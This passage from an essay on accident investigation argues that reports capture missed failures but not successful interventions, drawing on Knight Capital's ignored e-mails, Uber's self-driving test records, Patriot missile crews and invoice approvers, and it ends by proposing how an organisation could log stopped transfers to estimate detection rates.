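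These judgments benefit from hindsight. Once an investigator has described an accident, it is easy to name the safeguard that would have stopped it, but much harder to choose that safeguard beforehand from the many that a company could pay for. In the 90 minutes before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the disabled old code. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages, though they look like an obvious warning now. If similar e-mails arrived on most mornings, it was reasonable for staff to ignore them, even though doing so was disastrous that day.

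### The errors that leave no report

Suppose one company's approver stops 950 of 1,000 forged invoices and another's stops none of 50. Each lets 50 through. If investigators examine the five largest losses at each company, they will write ten reports about missed forgeries, and those reports won't show that the first approver is excellent and the second useless. To tell them apart, the investigators would need to know how many forgeries each approver had stopped.

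Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving its test cars while the software was driving. In one of them, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane, steered away and hit a parked car. The intervention may well have prevented a head-on collision, but it is on the list only because the car hit something.

Uber also kept records of its spot-checks only when managers found a violation. It identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, but couldn't say how many recordings managers had watched. Anyone deciding whether one operator per car was safe needed that number, because phone use was rampant if managers had watched 20 recordings and rare if they had watched 2,000.

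The Patriot record is incomplete in the same way. The number of missiles fired is known, but a crew that doubted its screen and held fire would have left no wreckage and probably prompted no inquiry. The 18% figure is the share of the American batteries' firings that were at friendly aircraft. The crews' detection rate can't be calculated from it without knowing how many misclassified aircraft they spared.

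Harm from waiting also tends to go uninvestigated. A regulator will investigate a trading loss of $460 million in a morning. If a thousand people each wait an extra month for a benefit because officials have to approve every payment, the harm may be serious, but there is no single event to investigate. Accident reports therefore tend to make acting too soon look like a bigger problem than acting too late.

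An organisation can correct some of this bias in its own records. Uber asked its operators to mark a takeover as "Critical" on a tablet if the situation was potentially hazardous, and a payment company could similarly have its clerks log each transfer they stop and whether it turned out to be harmful. The company could then estimate the detection rate by dividing the number of harmful transfers the clerks stopped by the total number of known harmful transfers, both stopped and missed. The estimate would still be too high, because some forged invoices are never discovered.
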